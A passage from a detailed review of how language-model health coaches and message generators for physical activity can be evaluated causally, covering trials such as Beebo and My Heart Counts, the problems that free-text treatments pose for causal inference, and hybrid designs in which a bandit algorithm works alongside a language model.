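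In interviews, people in both groups said that the plans, the garden and the notifications kept them on track. Few of those with Beebo named the chat as the most useful feature. Some also found Beebo's messages repetitive, even though the model received its last ten notifications each time, with an instruction to vary them. So replacing templates with a language model doesn't guarantee that messages won't become repetitive.

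Jörke and colleagues think the change in mindset could lead to more activity over a longer period. According to Stanford University's *An AI health coach could change your mindset*, the researchers also made it harder for the coach to show a benefit by giving both groups features that few commercial apps have, such as the garden. Both points are reasonable, and a study of 54 people could easily miss a small benefit, but so far there is no evidence that adding the coach made anyone walk more.

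### Why people may like support that doesn't change what they do

People with Beebo spent 5.6 times as long in the app and rated its advice more highly, but they did not become more active than people without it. In Beijing, students who received generated suggestions used less electricity than those who received the image report, although their chatbot sessions were slightly shorter (1.58 minutes compared with 1.90). Some of the time people spend in an app may be a burden to them.

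A coach can also please people by asking less of them. Participants liked that Beebo readily moved a missed session or replaced it with something easier. But one complained that it was "overprotective" and talked them out of exercising, and another said a paid trainer would have pushed harder. People completed 87% of their planned activity with Beebo and 83% without it. That comparison favours a flexible coach, because a plan is easier to complete if the coach keeps adjusting it to what the person is willing to do.

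Even a real change in beliefs could either encourage or discourage further exercise. One participant had thought she was not doing enough, but came to see digging in the garden as exercise. That view could give people the confidence to do more, or convince them that they already do plenty.

Another disadvantage of raters like those in the GPT-4 study is that they don't receive the messages in daily life. They read a full description of the situation, then judged one response to it. A message that seems warm and well chosen on its own may be tiresome if it is the fourth that week or arrives during a meeting.

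People also often fail to act on good intentions. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 trial in which chatbot conversations strengthened parents' intentions to have their children vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. The effect had disappeared after 45 days, and the conversations did not increase the number of parents who reported a vaccination.

### My Heart Counts

Researchers on My Heart Counts, a smartphone study of heart health, trained a language model to match its messages to a person's readiness to change, so that someone who has never considered exercising gets different encouragement from someone who already jogs. *Your Heart in Your Pocket* (Handler, 2026) reports that participants preferred the model's messages to those of human experts. The researchers are testing whether the preferred messages also make people walk more.

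*Design and Rationale of the My Heart Counts Cardiovascular Health Study* (Schmiedmayer, Johnson and colleagues) describes a two-week trial. Participants get a daily message from the model for one week and a generic reminder to reach 7,000 steps for the other, in random order. The main outcome is daily step count, compared between each person's two weeks.

The language model has a narrow role in this trial. It cannot read free text and works from a few facts, such as the person's stage of change, age and physical limitations. It sends a message every day, at a time the participant chooses. Bloom and the Beijing trial also followed fixed schedules, so none of the three trials tests whether a language model can decide when not to contact someone.

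The whole project, which also collects sensor data and health records, aims to recruit 15,000 people. For the trial, Schmiedmayer and colleagues plan on 1,000 participants, to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 500 steps a day. Under their assumptions about dropout and variation, 1,000 participants would be enough to detect a difference of about 270 steps. The smaller figure matters because 500 steps would be an unusually large effect for text messages. In PEARL, the learned nudges added 296 steps a day in the first month, compared with no nudges.

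One week is too short to show whether people get tired of the messages, and some of the first week's effect may carry over into the second. The generic reminder is also a weak comparison. If the model's messages work better, this might be because they vary from day to day or suit the person's stage of change, and a library of messages written by people could do both. The trial began recruiting in March 2026 and was still recruiting in May, when Handler described it without giving results.

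## Which guarantees are lost when the intervention is free text

Backward induction finds an optimal regime by comparing the average outcomes of the available options for every history. It requires a manageable set of options, data in which those options occurred, and the three assumptions behind the G-computation formula. Letting a language model compose the messages affects these requirements in different ways and may make one of them easier to meet.

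### Too many options to compare

A language model builds a message from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^235 possible messages of 50 tokens. Almost all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try.

A huge number of options is not always a problem. A drug dose can take infinitely many values, but 50 mg and 51 mg presumably have almost the same effect, so data on one dose help predict the effect of the other. Messages can't be ordered this way. Adding "not" can reverse a piece of advice, and two messages with no words in common may mean the same thing.

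Researchers can convert each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers. They would then need to know how quickly a message's effect changes with distance in this space. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) points out that even when this rate is known, the regret of algorithms that search such spaces grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. One of the paper's embeddings has 384 dimensions. A programme can still find the best of the messages it has compared, but the model might have been able to write a much better one.

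### Exact messages almost never recur

Suppose a model chooses each token of a 50-token message with probability 0.5, which would make the text fairly predictable. The probability of that exact message is 0.5^50, or about 10^-15. If an app generated a billion messages a day from the same input, it would produce this one about once every 3,000 years.

The probability of any exact message is above zero, so positivity strictly holds. But it is useful only if each option has a real chance of being chosen, and here none does. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, describe the same problem with university course descriptions, almost all of which occur only once. They add that knowing the effect of one exact description would be of little use, since nobody wants every course to have the same one. Likewise, no behavioural support programme would send a participant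 the same sentence for six months.

Positivity can also fail within a message, because the beginning of a text nearly determines what follows. A message that opens with a question about a sore knee will almost certainly suggest a gentle activity, so the data will contain hardly any messages that open this way and then suggest a brisk walk. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, therefore estimate what would happen if a feature became more or less likely at each position in the text. This requires less variation in the data than comparing texts that always have the feature with texts that never do.

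Exact sequences are also rare when the app chooses from a short list of options. If it chooses uniformly among four options at 30 decision points, any particular sequence has a probability of 1 in 4^30, or about 10^-18, which is a thousand times less likely than the 50-token message. But each option still occurs at about a quarter of the decision points, so researchers can estimate its effect at a single moment, or use regression to combine information from different sequences. A free-text message does not recur even when each decision point is considered separately.

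### One label for many treatments

Grouping messages into one option, such as "a supportive message", creates an option that can occur thousands of times, but it makes consistency doubtful because the label covers many different treatments.

Suppose that 70% of a model's supportive messages suggest a time for a walk and add 60 steps, while the other 30% only offer praise and add 10. The average effect is 45 steps. If another model suggests a time in only 30% of its supportive messages, the average effect is 25 steps, although both models' messages are labelled "supportive" and each kind of message has the same effect as before.

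The suggestions in HeartSteps were also a compound treatment, but people had written them in advance, so another team could draw from the same collection in the same way. With a language model, the mixture of messages depends on the model, its instructions and the information it receives about each participant. Defining the treatment more narrowly makes consistency more plausible but leaves less data on each treatment.

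The mixture can also change during a trial. If a provider updates the model, the average effect in this example could fall from 45 steps to 25 without any change to the app's code. People who join before and after the update would follow different regimes, and the trial would estimate some average of the two. A learning algorithm such as PEARL's also changes its rule during a trial, but its designers can record every change and the resulting probabilities.

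Researchers can avoid this problem by specifying an exact version of the model. For instance, *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) lists the dated releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used in its experiments. In a long trial, the provider must also keep that version available, unless the team stores and runs the model itself.

### An assumption that may be easier to meet

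A human coach might act on a limp that nobody recorded, which would violate the sequential randomisation assumption. A language model can act only on its input, so if the app stores all of that input, no unrecorded fact about the participant can have directly influenced the decision.

The analyst still needs to know how likely the model was to send a message, and can estimate this by running the same version on the same input many times. If it sends a message in 60 of 100 runs, the probability is about 0.6. If it sends a message in all 100, there are practically no data on what happens when people in that situation receive no message, and positivity fails again.

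### Weights that explode

Suppose the team rewrites the model's instructions and wants to use the old messages to estimate how well the new version would work. Off-policy evaluation would weight each old message by its probability under the new instructions divided by its probability under the old ones. This weight is the product of the same ratio for each token in the message. If the new instructions make every token in a 50-token message 1.1 times as likely, the message gets a weight of 1.1^50, or about 117.

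Since the weights average 1, other messages must count for much less. Suppose the ratio at each token is either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. Then 1,000 weighted messages of 50 tokens are worth about as much as 608 unweighted ones. With 500 tokens per message, they are worth about 7. For a regime that sends each person thirty 50-token messages, weighted data from 1,000 people would be worth less than unweighted data from one person.

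Weighting may therefore work for a single short message and a small change in the instructions, but it will not work for a long series of messages. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with text generated by their earlier versions, shows that, in general, the variance of these weights grows exponentially with the length of the text.

*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) describes a way to learn, from users' reactions, which instructions to give a model. The method weights the generated sentences and also considers which instructions produced them. It still needs variety in the logged data, and the paper warns of bias when the earlier system did not explore all the options.

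Calculating any of these weights also requires the probabilities. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) point out that a free-text recommendation is only one sample of what a model might have recommended and does not show how likely the alternatives were. Their system avoids the problem by restricting the model to 25 combinations of fluid and drug doses.

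### Plausible advice and good outcomes

Even unlimited data would not by itself lead a language model to choose the optimal regime. The model is trained to predict text and follow instructions, and neither objective depends on whether a particular participant will be walking more in six months. Pei and colleagues add that people can mistake a fluent explanation of a recommendation for evidence that the treatment works.

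Training a model to imitate good practice does not solve this. In the earlier example, more people responded to coaching at the eight-week review, but starting with text messages gave the better final result. If most coaches judged treatments by early response, a model trained on their notes would recommend coaching first. Its recommendation would be confident and sensibly argued, but people would walk an average of 4 minutes less a week than if they had started with text messages.

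Developers could instead train the model on the final outcome. But if each participant gets thirty 50-token messages, a single outcome has to guide the choice of 1,500 tokens. Most of those tokens probably made no difference, and the outcome does not show which ones did. Pei and colleagues avoided this kind of training for their sepsis system partly because the only outcome, survival, comes at the end of the hospital stay.

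### What a trial can still establish

Experts usually chose the thresholds in existing JITAIs, so most of their decision rules never had a proof of optimality to lose. Replacing these rules with a language model still gives up rules that people can read and a fixed set of options whose effects researchers could have estimated.

What a trial can estimate depends on how researchers define the treatment.

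| Treatment | Does it mean the same thing throughout? | Does it occur often enough? | What a trial can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact message | Yes | Almost never | Practically nothing |
| A generated supportive message | Only with the same model, instructions and kind of participant | Yes, if the app randomises the type of message | The average effect of this model's supportive messages |
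| Any generated message, compared with none | Only with the same model, instructions and kind of participant | Yes, if the app randomises whether to send it | The average effect of sending what the model writes |
| The whole system | Yes, if nobody changes it | Yes, if researchers randomise people to it | The system's value compared with another programme |

When a language model writes the messages, the regime is the whole system, including the exact model version, its instructions, tools and memory, and the settings that control how randomly it picks tokens. If researchers randomise people to this system or to a simple rule, the difference in average outcomes is a valid estimate of the difference in value between the two regimes, even though nobody can list the messages in advance. The trial can show that the system is better than the simple rule, but another set of instructions might be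 better still.

A micro-randomised trial can also randomise whether to send a generated message. The trial with psychotherapy students did this with generated feedback. The causal excursion effect is then an average over the messages the model would have written.

The app could generate each message before the coin toss and store it even if it does not send it. Researchers could then take all the messages that suggested a time for a walk and compare outcomes when the app sent them with outcomes when it withheld them. This would give a sound estimate of how well such messages work compared with silence. It would not show that suggesting a time made them work, since the model may suggest one mostly on days when people are free.

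### Finding out which feature worked

Knowing why a message worked would help the team write better instructions. The simplest analysis is to compare results for messages with and without some feature, such as praise. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, show that this comparison can give the wrong answer even when researchers assign the texts to people at random.

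Suppose the walking app assigns generated messages at random, with these results.

| | Share that suggest a time | Steps if they suggest a time | Steps if they do not | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With praise | 20% | 170 | 110 | 122 |
| Without praise | 80% | 160 | 100 | 148 |

Praise adds 10 steps whether or not the message suggests a time. But messages with praise are followed by 26 fewer steps on average than messages without it, because they usually don't suggest a time. Random assignment made the recipients alike on average, but messages with and without praise still differed in how often they suggested a time.

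Fong and Grimmer set out four assumptions under which the simple comparison is correct:

- Each person responds only to the text that he or she receives.
- Researchers assign texts at random, and every text has some chance of being chosen.
- The feature of interest and the text's other relevant features together account for how people respond on average, and every combination of the other features occurs both with and without the feature of interest.
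- The feature of interest is unrelated to the other features, or the other features do not affect the outcome.

A well-run experiment can guarantee the first two assumptions but not the last two. In the table, the fourth fails because praise and suggesting a time are related and both affect walking. This is the same problem as confounding in ordinary records, except that all the possible confounders are in the text, so a researcher who thinks of one can measure it and adjust for it.

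Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles from two leading political science journals, including 29 survey experiments. In 66% of these, the feature of interest might have been confounded with another feature. In 97%, researchers used only one text for each condition, so the results might not apply to other wordings of the same content.

Their remedy is to use many versions of each text. In two surveys with about 2,000 respondents each, they combined arguments about the 2019 Hong Kong protests in many ways. Mentioning that the United States had already made legal commitments to Hong Kong substantially increased support for the protesters. Nakamura and Imai reanalysed the experiment and found that this effect depended on where in the text the argument appeared.

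#### Choosing the feature after seeing the results

Researchers often do not know which features matter until they have read the messages. This creates another problem, which *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) discusses at length. If a team reads the messages alongside the step counts, it may notice that messages about the weather did well and then define "mentions the weather" as the feature. Some such pattern will almost always turn up by chance. A different random assignment could also have led the team to define other features, so it is unclear what the estimate would mean over repeated trials.

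Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the data in half at random. The team explores one half freely, writes down its definitions, and only then uses the other half, once, to estimate the effects. This prevents the team from testing a pattern on the data that suggested it, but each step has only half the data. Splitting also doesn't address confounding by other features, so the fourth assumption is still necessary.

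#### Using the model's internal representation

Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, deal with unknown confounding features by using the language model's internal representation of a text, the long lists of numbers it computes before producing that text. These numbers contain everything that determines the text, including features that researchers have not thought of.

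In the experiment, researchers give the model randomly chosen instructions, show each resulting text to a random respondent, and record the response and the model's internal representation of the text. A neural network then condenses the representation into a short summary of the features, other than the one of interest, that help predict the response. A doubly robust estimator compares texts with and without the feature of interest, adjusting for this summary. Adjusting for the full representation would not work because it determines whether the feature is present, so two texts with the same representation could not differ in that feature.

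Imai and Nakamura applied the method to short biographies of political candidates and found that mentioning military experience significantly affected how voters rated the candidates. In simulations, the method was less biased than earlier methods, and its confidence intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should.

The method requires that the feature can change while the other relevant features stay the same. This is plausible for suggesting a time but much less so for being supportive, because making a message more supportive also changes its tone, its length and probably its advice. Nakamura and Imai recommend including such unavoidable changes in the definition of the treatment. The estimate would then be the combined effect of all these changes, which is less useful for deciding what to put in the instructions.

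Other requirements suit behavioural support poorly. The model must always produce the same text from the same instructions, and Imai and Nakamura advise against models with a memory. They also assume the instructions are random, but a walking app's instructions would include the participant's recent activity. If the model praises people mostly after a good day, researchers estimating the effect of praise would have to adjust for the good day as well as the rest of the message.

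The researchers also need the model's internal representation, which providers of proprietary models usually don't share. They can partly work around this by having an open model reproduce the messages exactly and recording that model's representation instead.

#### Choosing the texts before the experiment

*AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (Ben-Michael and Branson, 2026) proposes a method that needs no access to the model's internals. A model generates many candidate texts, and researchers sample from them so that texts with and without the feature are similar in other respects. In the praise example, they would choose more of the messages that both contain praise and suggest a time.

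This reduces confounding, but the chosen messages are no longer typical of what the model writes. If participants would normally get praise without a suggested time, an experiment that mostly leaves it out may give a poor estimate of the effect of praise in the app. Ben-Michael and Branson's method lets researchers decide how much of one problem to accept to reduce the other. The messages are also similar only in the features that the researchers' embedding or list captures.

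All these methods estimate average effects of features. A team could use the results to improve its instructions, but not to identify the best message for a particular participant at a given moment.

### Can a language model do the learning itself?

If a language model could read the results of its earlier messages, try alternatives and plan ahead, it might approach a good regime without any of this analysis. Researchers have tested these abilities on bandit problems and simple planning tasks with known right answers.

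Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of buttons to press. In the main version, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. After each press, the model received the history of its choices and rewards. With the simplest instructions, GPT-4 never pressed the best button again after the early rounds in more than 60% of runs. An app that chose messages this way could stop sending its best message after a few unlucky days. In other set-ups, models kept pressing all the buttons about equally often and never settled on the best.

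The only combination of model and instructions that worked reliably was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a summary of each button's average reward that ordinary code had calculated. Such a summary is easy to make for five buttons, but much harder when the right choice depends on the participant's situation and each situation occurs only a few times.

#### Using past results and proposing new options

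Newer models are better at using past results. Harris and Slivkins tested this separately from exploration in a revised paper that includes models up to GPT-5.2. They gave each model a history of button presses and rewards and asked for the best next choice. GPT-5-mini always found the button with the highest average reward.

The models did worse when the best choice depended on the context. In one test, they were given a description of the things in a room and had to choose an action, such as eating the food or leaving. The reward depended on both the room and the action in a complicated way. A linear regression chose correctly only about 70% of the time, but still did better than GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o.

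These models are no longer current, and an agent that can run code could fit the regression itself. In a simpler test with numerical contexts, access to code helped GPT-4 enough to outperform GPT-5.2 without code. But in the test with rooms, GPT-4o did worst when it had access to code. An agent also has to choose a suitable method, and a walking app could more simply use ordinary software to run the regression every night.

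Language models were much better at suggesting what to try. Harris and Slivkins had small models pick ten films out of 1,682 for each user, then ran a standard bandit algorithm on those ten. Over 1,000 rounds, the algorithm earned an average total reward of 672 or 735, depending on the model, compared with 570 for ten random films. For open-ended questions, where the options were all possible answers, the models' suggestions earned average rewards of about 0.5 to 0.6, while random points in the embedding space earned less than 0.1. This ability is useful because free text is hard to optimise when the set of possible messages is enormous, and a model can reduce that set to a few worth testing.

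#### Planning ahead

Bandit problems do not test planning, because a choice has no effect on later rewards. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) uses a task in which choices do affect later rewards. At each step, the model either works or recharges. Working earns more when the model's energy is high but uses up energy, while recharging carries a small penalty. A walking app has a similar problem when it decides whether to send a prompt now or save the participant's attention for later.

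Zhang and colleagues measured how far the model's total reward fell short of the best possible. Before each test, they gave the model two examples of optimal play. They also trained some versions further (fine-tuning) on optimal decisions from 3,200 similar tasks.

| Number of decisions | Random choices | Examples only | Examples and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6% | 15.9% | 3% |
| 10 | 49.6% | 31.1% | 15% |
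| 15 | 46.4% | 43.2% | 15% |

With examples alone, the model planned fairly well over 5 decisions but was hardly better than chance over 15. Fine-tuning helped a lot, but the model still lost 15% of the possible reward over 15 decisions. By comparison, HeartSteps V2 had 450 decisions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, so the figures for examples alone may underestimate what the strongest models can do.

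The paper also proves an upper limit on the shortfall, and this limit shrinks with more training data and more examples. The proof is for a single, simplified layer of a language model and assumes that the Q-values are a linear function of known features. It also assumes that the model's errors stay bounded in the situations its own choices lead to. Real language models have many layers, so the proof does not guarantee the fine-tuned model's performance, even on the paper's own tasks.

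Fine-tuning of this kind also requires knowing the right answers in advance. Zhang and colleagues could calculate them by backward induction because they had designed the tasks and knew all the probabilities. The examples also had to be good, because the fine-tuned model's shortfall over 5 decisions rose from about 3% to about 20% when they came from random play. For a walking programme, the answers could come from simulated participants like those used to test HeartSteps V2. The model would then learn to plan for the simulated participants, and its plans would reflect any mistakes in how the simulation represents boredom and burden.

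## Combining a language model with an explicit decision rule, 2024 to 2026

Language models write well and are good at suggesting what to try, but they are less reliable at learning from noisy results. A bandit can learn from such results if it has a short list of options and a reward signal. Since 2024, several research groups have combined the two, using the language model to suggest or write options and the bandit to learn which to choose. When an explicit rule selects from a finite list and the probability of selecting each option is known, it restores some of the guarantees lost when a language model makes the choice, but only for the options on that list.

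| What the language model does | What the explicit rule does | What is on the finite list | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the message | A bandit picks the behaviour change technique | Techniques | 54 people over 28 days |
| Reads what the person writes and blocks unsuitable messages | A bandit picks the message | Types of message | Simulation |
| Writes the message | A bandit picks the model's instructions and learns from features of the text | Instructions | Simulation |
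| Gives each treatment a probability | An estimate of long-term value selects among sampled treatments | Combinations of drug and fluid doses | Hospital records |

### A bandit picks the technique and the model writes

In the walking programme, a bandit could choose one of four techniques each day: stressing the benefits of exercise (gain-framing), stressing the harms of inactivity (loss-framing), asking the participant to keep track of her walking (self-monitoring), or telling her how others are doing (social comparison). A language model would then write a message that uses the chosen technique and responds to what she wrote that morning.

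Exact messages still almost never recur, but each technique does. With Thompson sampling, the team can calculate each technique's probability from the stored estimates. If the team sets a lower limit on these probabilities, positivity holds for techniques. Researchers can then estimate a technique's effect at a single moment, or use the data to evaluate a different rule for choosing techniques. The usual regret bound also applies, as long as the reward model is correct and each technique's average effect in a given context stays the same. To keep that effect the same, the team has to use the same language model and instructions throughout.

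These guarantees apply to the techniques as this particular model carries them out. In the field study described below, one message that should have stressed the harms of inactivity ended by urging the reader to keep reaping the benefits of walking. Researchers can estimate the effect of telling the model to use loss-framing, but this may differ from the effect of loss-framing itself. The regret bound doesn't cover the wording, so a bandit could find the best of the four techniques while the model wrote mediocre messages for all of them.

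### Five message systems over 28 days

Researchers in Toronto, Salzburg and elsewhere compared this hybrid with four other systems. They published two papers about the same 54 people. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* gives the full statistics, and *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* adds interviews with nine participants.

Every day, participants rated their mood, stress, confidence about exercising and willingness to exercise with others. They also said whether they were focused more on achieving gains or avoiding losses, and wrote a short reflection on their day. The app then picked one of five systems with equal probability and sent one message, which the participant rated from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (very helpful). GPT-4 Turbo wrote the generated messages.

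| System | What picks the technique | Text | Ratings | Mean rating (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random templates | Chance | Template | 181 | 2.62 (0.10) |
| Bandit templates | Bandit | Template | 191 | 2.76 (0.09) |
| Model alone | Language model | Generated | 188 | 3.79 (0.08) |
| Model with history | Language model | Generated | 198 | 3.89 (0.09) |
| Hybrid | Bandit | Generated | 183 | 3.79 (0.08) |

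Participants rated generated messages about one point higher than templates. The differences among the three systems with generated messages could easily be due to chance. The bandit made no clear difference with templates either, since its advantage over random choice was only about as large as its standard error.

The hybrid's messages and those of the model alone had identical unadjusted averages, but after adjusting for the technique and the participant's state that day, the researchers estimated that the hybrid's were 0.20 points better (p = 0.117). The adjustment compares the two systems as if they had sent the same mix of techniques, but the hybrid sent more of the techniques that people rated lower. Because each system is also meant to choose the technique, the unadjusted averages are the fairer comparison.

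When the language model picked the technique, it chose gain-framing 60 to 70% of the time. The bandits spread their choices more evenly, perhaps partly because they had learned little. The template system and the hybrid each used a single bandit for all their participants, so each bandit had fewer than 200 ratings to learn from. If a bandit had divided these equally among the four techniques, the standard error of the difference between any two would have been about 0.25 points, slightly more than the estimated 0.23-point advantage of gain-framing over self-monitoring.

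The bandits probably didn't tailor the technique to the person. The published formula predicts a rating by adding a context term and a technique term. The context term is the same for every technique, so it cancels out when the algorithm compares them. A bandit that follows this formula searches for the technique with the highest average rating and treats confident and discouraged participants alike. The researchers later found no clear sign that the best technique depended on the context variables, so tailoring may have made little difference.

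#### Does the choice of technique matter?

The tie between the hybrid and the model alone may mean that choosing the technique matters less than responding to what people write. The adjusted ratings support this. Always using gain-framing would have raised the average rating by only about 0.3 points compared with picking techniques at random, while generated text raised it by about one point. In the interviews, people complained about templates that ignored their reflections. One person wrote a whole paragraph and got a template asking for the minutes walked. On other days, the same person was pleased with a response that addressed each of four separate things.

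But besides responding to people, the generated messages had the advantage of being longer and more varied. There was only one template for each technique, so someone who took part every day would have seen each of the four about three times. No group received generated messages that ignored the reflection, so the study can't show how much of the one-point gap came from responding to it.

The other interpretation is that self-rated helpfulness cannot measure the value of exploration. Exploring can make today's message less helpful, because the app sends a technique that may not work, and any benefit comes later. In this study, that benefit could be attributed to the wrong system. If a hybrid message led someone to discover that social comparison motivated her, she might also have responded better to the next day's message, whichever system sent it.

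People may also prefer the messages that call for the least effort. A reminder about the harms of inactivity could be unpleasant and still get someone to walk. The model working alone received no ratings, so nothing would have corrected its gain-framing if that had been a poor choice for these participants, though the history version did receive recent ratings. A bandit would eventually correct such a mistake, but only if its reward measured walking, and both bandits here were learning which messages people liked instead.

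Several interviewees said they liked receiving techniques they would not have chosen themselves. One said being compared with others could help or harm, depending on mood. These comments are weak evidence for the bandits, because everyone received messages from all five systems and nobody spent a month with one that mostly used gain-framing.

I find the first reading a convincing explanation of the ratings. The study did not measure activity, so it cannot show which system would make people more active. A better test would randomise each person to one system for several months and count their steps.

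#### Who took part

The participants were mostly students and other young adults at a university, with an average age of 21.7. Older people, or people who dislike writing about their day, might respond differently. Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 completed at least one daily assessment and only 28 completed the final questionnaire. Those 54 rated 941 of a possible 1,512 messages.

This dropout probably affects the average ratings more than the differences between systems. People who found the messages useless may have left early, which would make every system look better. But the app picked a system separately each day, and all five received similar numbers of ratings, so there is no sign that people skipped one system's messages more than another's.

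The only longer-term outcome was a questionnaire about motivation to exercise, which 28 people completed twice. The second time, they felt less guilty about not exercising but agreed more strongly that exercise was a waste of time. Neither change was significant after correction for the 24 items. The second questionnaire also took place during the final exam period. Even a clear change could not have been attributed to any one system, since each person had used all five.

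### The model blocks unsuitable messages

People can also write the messages themselves and use a language model only to interpret what participants say. If a participant reports a sore knee, a bandit whose only inputs are her location and recent steps will keep suggesting walks. Adding a variable for every possible obstacle would leave the bandit with too little data on each.

*Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) uses Thompson sampling to propose either a message or no message. If it proposes a message and the person has mentioned a preference or problem, a language model reads what the person said and decides whether to send the message. The language model can block messages but cannot write or choose them, so behavioural scientists keep control of the content.

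They tested the filter on simulated people over 50 days. In the simulation, a message adds more steps if it suits the person's situation, but every message makes the person respond less to later ones. Being unable to walk also makes the person more likely to quit. In one setting, where the person is unable to walk on about a quarter of days, the median total reward was 919.9 with the filter and 622.5 without it.

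The model's decisions sometimes differed from the simulation's. When a simulated person who could not walk wrote that she was dealing with anxiety, the model allowed the message because encouragement might help. The simulation counted this as a mistake, but it might have been the right decision for a real person.

#### Where the improvement came from

Karine and Marlin's *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (2025) tested the idea with more varied descriptions. ChatGPT wrote 1,000 descriptions, half of them for people who could not walk. The largest of three language models judged 99.9% correctly, and the two smaller ones 88% and 92%. In this simulation, messages that arrived when people could not walk made them more likely to quit. The filter helped considerably when simulated people were unable to walk on 25% or more of days,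 but made little difference when they were unable to walk on fewer than 10%.

Unexpectedly, with the filter, people who were often unable to walk gained more steps in total than people who rarely were, although they took no steps on their bad days. The filter had given them a rest from messages, so they responded better afterwards. Ordinary Thompson sampling ignores this delayed benefit and sends too many messages. Part of the improvement therefore came from sending fewer messages, and a simpler remedy, such as the dosage correction in HeartSteps V2, might have achieved some of it.

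The language model also had the advantage of instructions that described how messages affect habituation and the risk of quitting in the simulation. It would not have this advantage in a real programme, because nobody has equally reliable rules for real people.

#### What happens to the bandit's data

The filter keeps the list of options finite, but it can distort what the bandit learns. Karine and Marlin update the bandit with the action after filtering, so a blocked message counts as a decision to send nothing. Suppose a participant has a sore knee at a quarter of decision points, the bandit proposes a prompt half the time, and the filter blocks every prompt when her knee is sore.

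| | Share of decision points | Average steps in the next 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Able to walk, prompt sent | 37.5% | 350 |
| Able to walk, no prompt | 37.5% | 300 |
| Sore knee, no prompt | 25% | 100 |

A prompt adds 50 steps when she can walk. But she averages 220 steps without a prompt, counting both the moments when she can walk and those when she can't, so the bandit would estimate that a prompt adds 130. The sore knee is an unmeasured confounder for the bandit, even though the language model has that information. The problem hardly arises in the first paper's simulation, because the simulated people take almost no steps without a message, whether or not they can walk.

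Running the filter before the bandit chooses would solve this. The app could treat blocked moments as unavailable, as HeartSteps did when people were driving. The bandit would then learn only from the remaining moments, comparing 350 with 300 steps and finding the correct effect of 50. Sequential randomisation and positivity would hold at those moments, and the usual regret bound would apply under its usual assumptions. Researchers would still not know from the data whether the filter had blocked messages that would have helped. To find out, they would have to randomise some doubtful cases, such as anxiety, while always blocking prompts to people with an injury.

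#### Real descriptions are messier

ChatGPT wrote each description to express one of two states, but real people are often less clear. *Graphing the Everyday* (Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which 16 people described their day to a voice assistant. A language model turned each conversation into a structured record of events, places and free time, and the participants checked these records.

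Participants found many mistakes in the records. Of their 221 comments, 20 were about missing events, 20 about events in the wrong order and 16 about wrong times. One person had said that studying started at two, but the record listed the time from two to six as free. An app using that record could have sent a prompt in the middle of a study session. Some participants also pointed out that having free time did not mean they had the energy to walk.

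Reconstructing a whole day is harder than recognising a sprained ankle, and the study extracted the events with GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Current models should make fewer such mistakes, but they still depend on people saying what matters. Karine and Marlin note that people may be least likely to answer when something serious has happened.

### A bandit picks the instructions and learns from the text

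A bandit can choose which instructions to give the language model instead of choosing a technique. An ordinary bandit would record only which instructions it used and how the person responded. It would ignore the message itself, although the same instructions may produce very different messages.

In *Generator-Mediated Bandits*, Brooks, Durham and colleagues (2025) developed GAMBITTS, an algorithm that converts each message the language model generates into a few numerical features, such as how optimistic or formal it is. One model describes which features each set of instructions tends to produce in each context, and a second predicts the reward from the features and the context. GAMBITTS then uses Thompson sampling to choose a set of instructions, based on the rewards that the two models together predict.

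In the earlier example, messages that suggested a time for a walk added 60 steps, and messages that only offered praise added 10. Suppose the app has learned this from two sets of instructions, and the team writes a third that leads the model to suggest a time in 90% of messages and only offer praise in the rest. The algorithm can predict an average gain of 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55 steps before anyone receives a message from the new instructions, whereas an ordinary bandit would have to send some of those messages first to estimate their effect.

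Before the programme begins, the team can also learn what each set of instructions produces by generating thousands of messages without sending them. The team then needs participants' responses only to learn how the features affect the reward.

#### The regret bound

Let K be the number of instructions, C the number of possible contexts, T the number of decisions and d the number of features. Let σ_1 measure how much the reward varies because of the generated text, and σ_2 how much it varies for other reasons. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

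Ordinary Thompson sampling: (σ_1 + σ_2) × √(CKT)

GAMBITTS with messages generated in advance: σ_2 × d × √T + T × √(εT)

The second bound assumes that the reward is a linear function of the features. The error in the model of what the instructions produce is at most ε. If ε is small enough, the last term is negligible and the bound no longer grows with the number of instructions.

Whether this helps depends on how many sets of instructions there are. Suppose there are four contexts and five features, and σ_1 is close to zero. With four sets of instructions, √(CK) is 4, and the ordinary bound is slightly better. With 40 sets, √(CK) is about 12.6, and GAMBITTS has the better bound. The error ε also has to be very small. With 450 decisions and σ_2 equal to 1, it would have to be about 0.0001 or less for the last term to be no larger than the first. Reaching that level could take a great many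 generated messages, but they cost little to generate.

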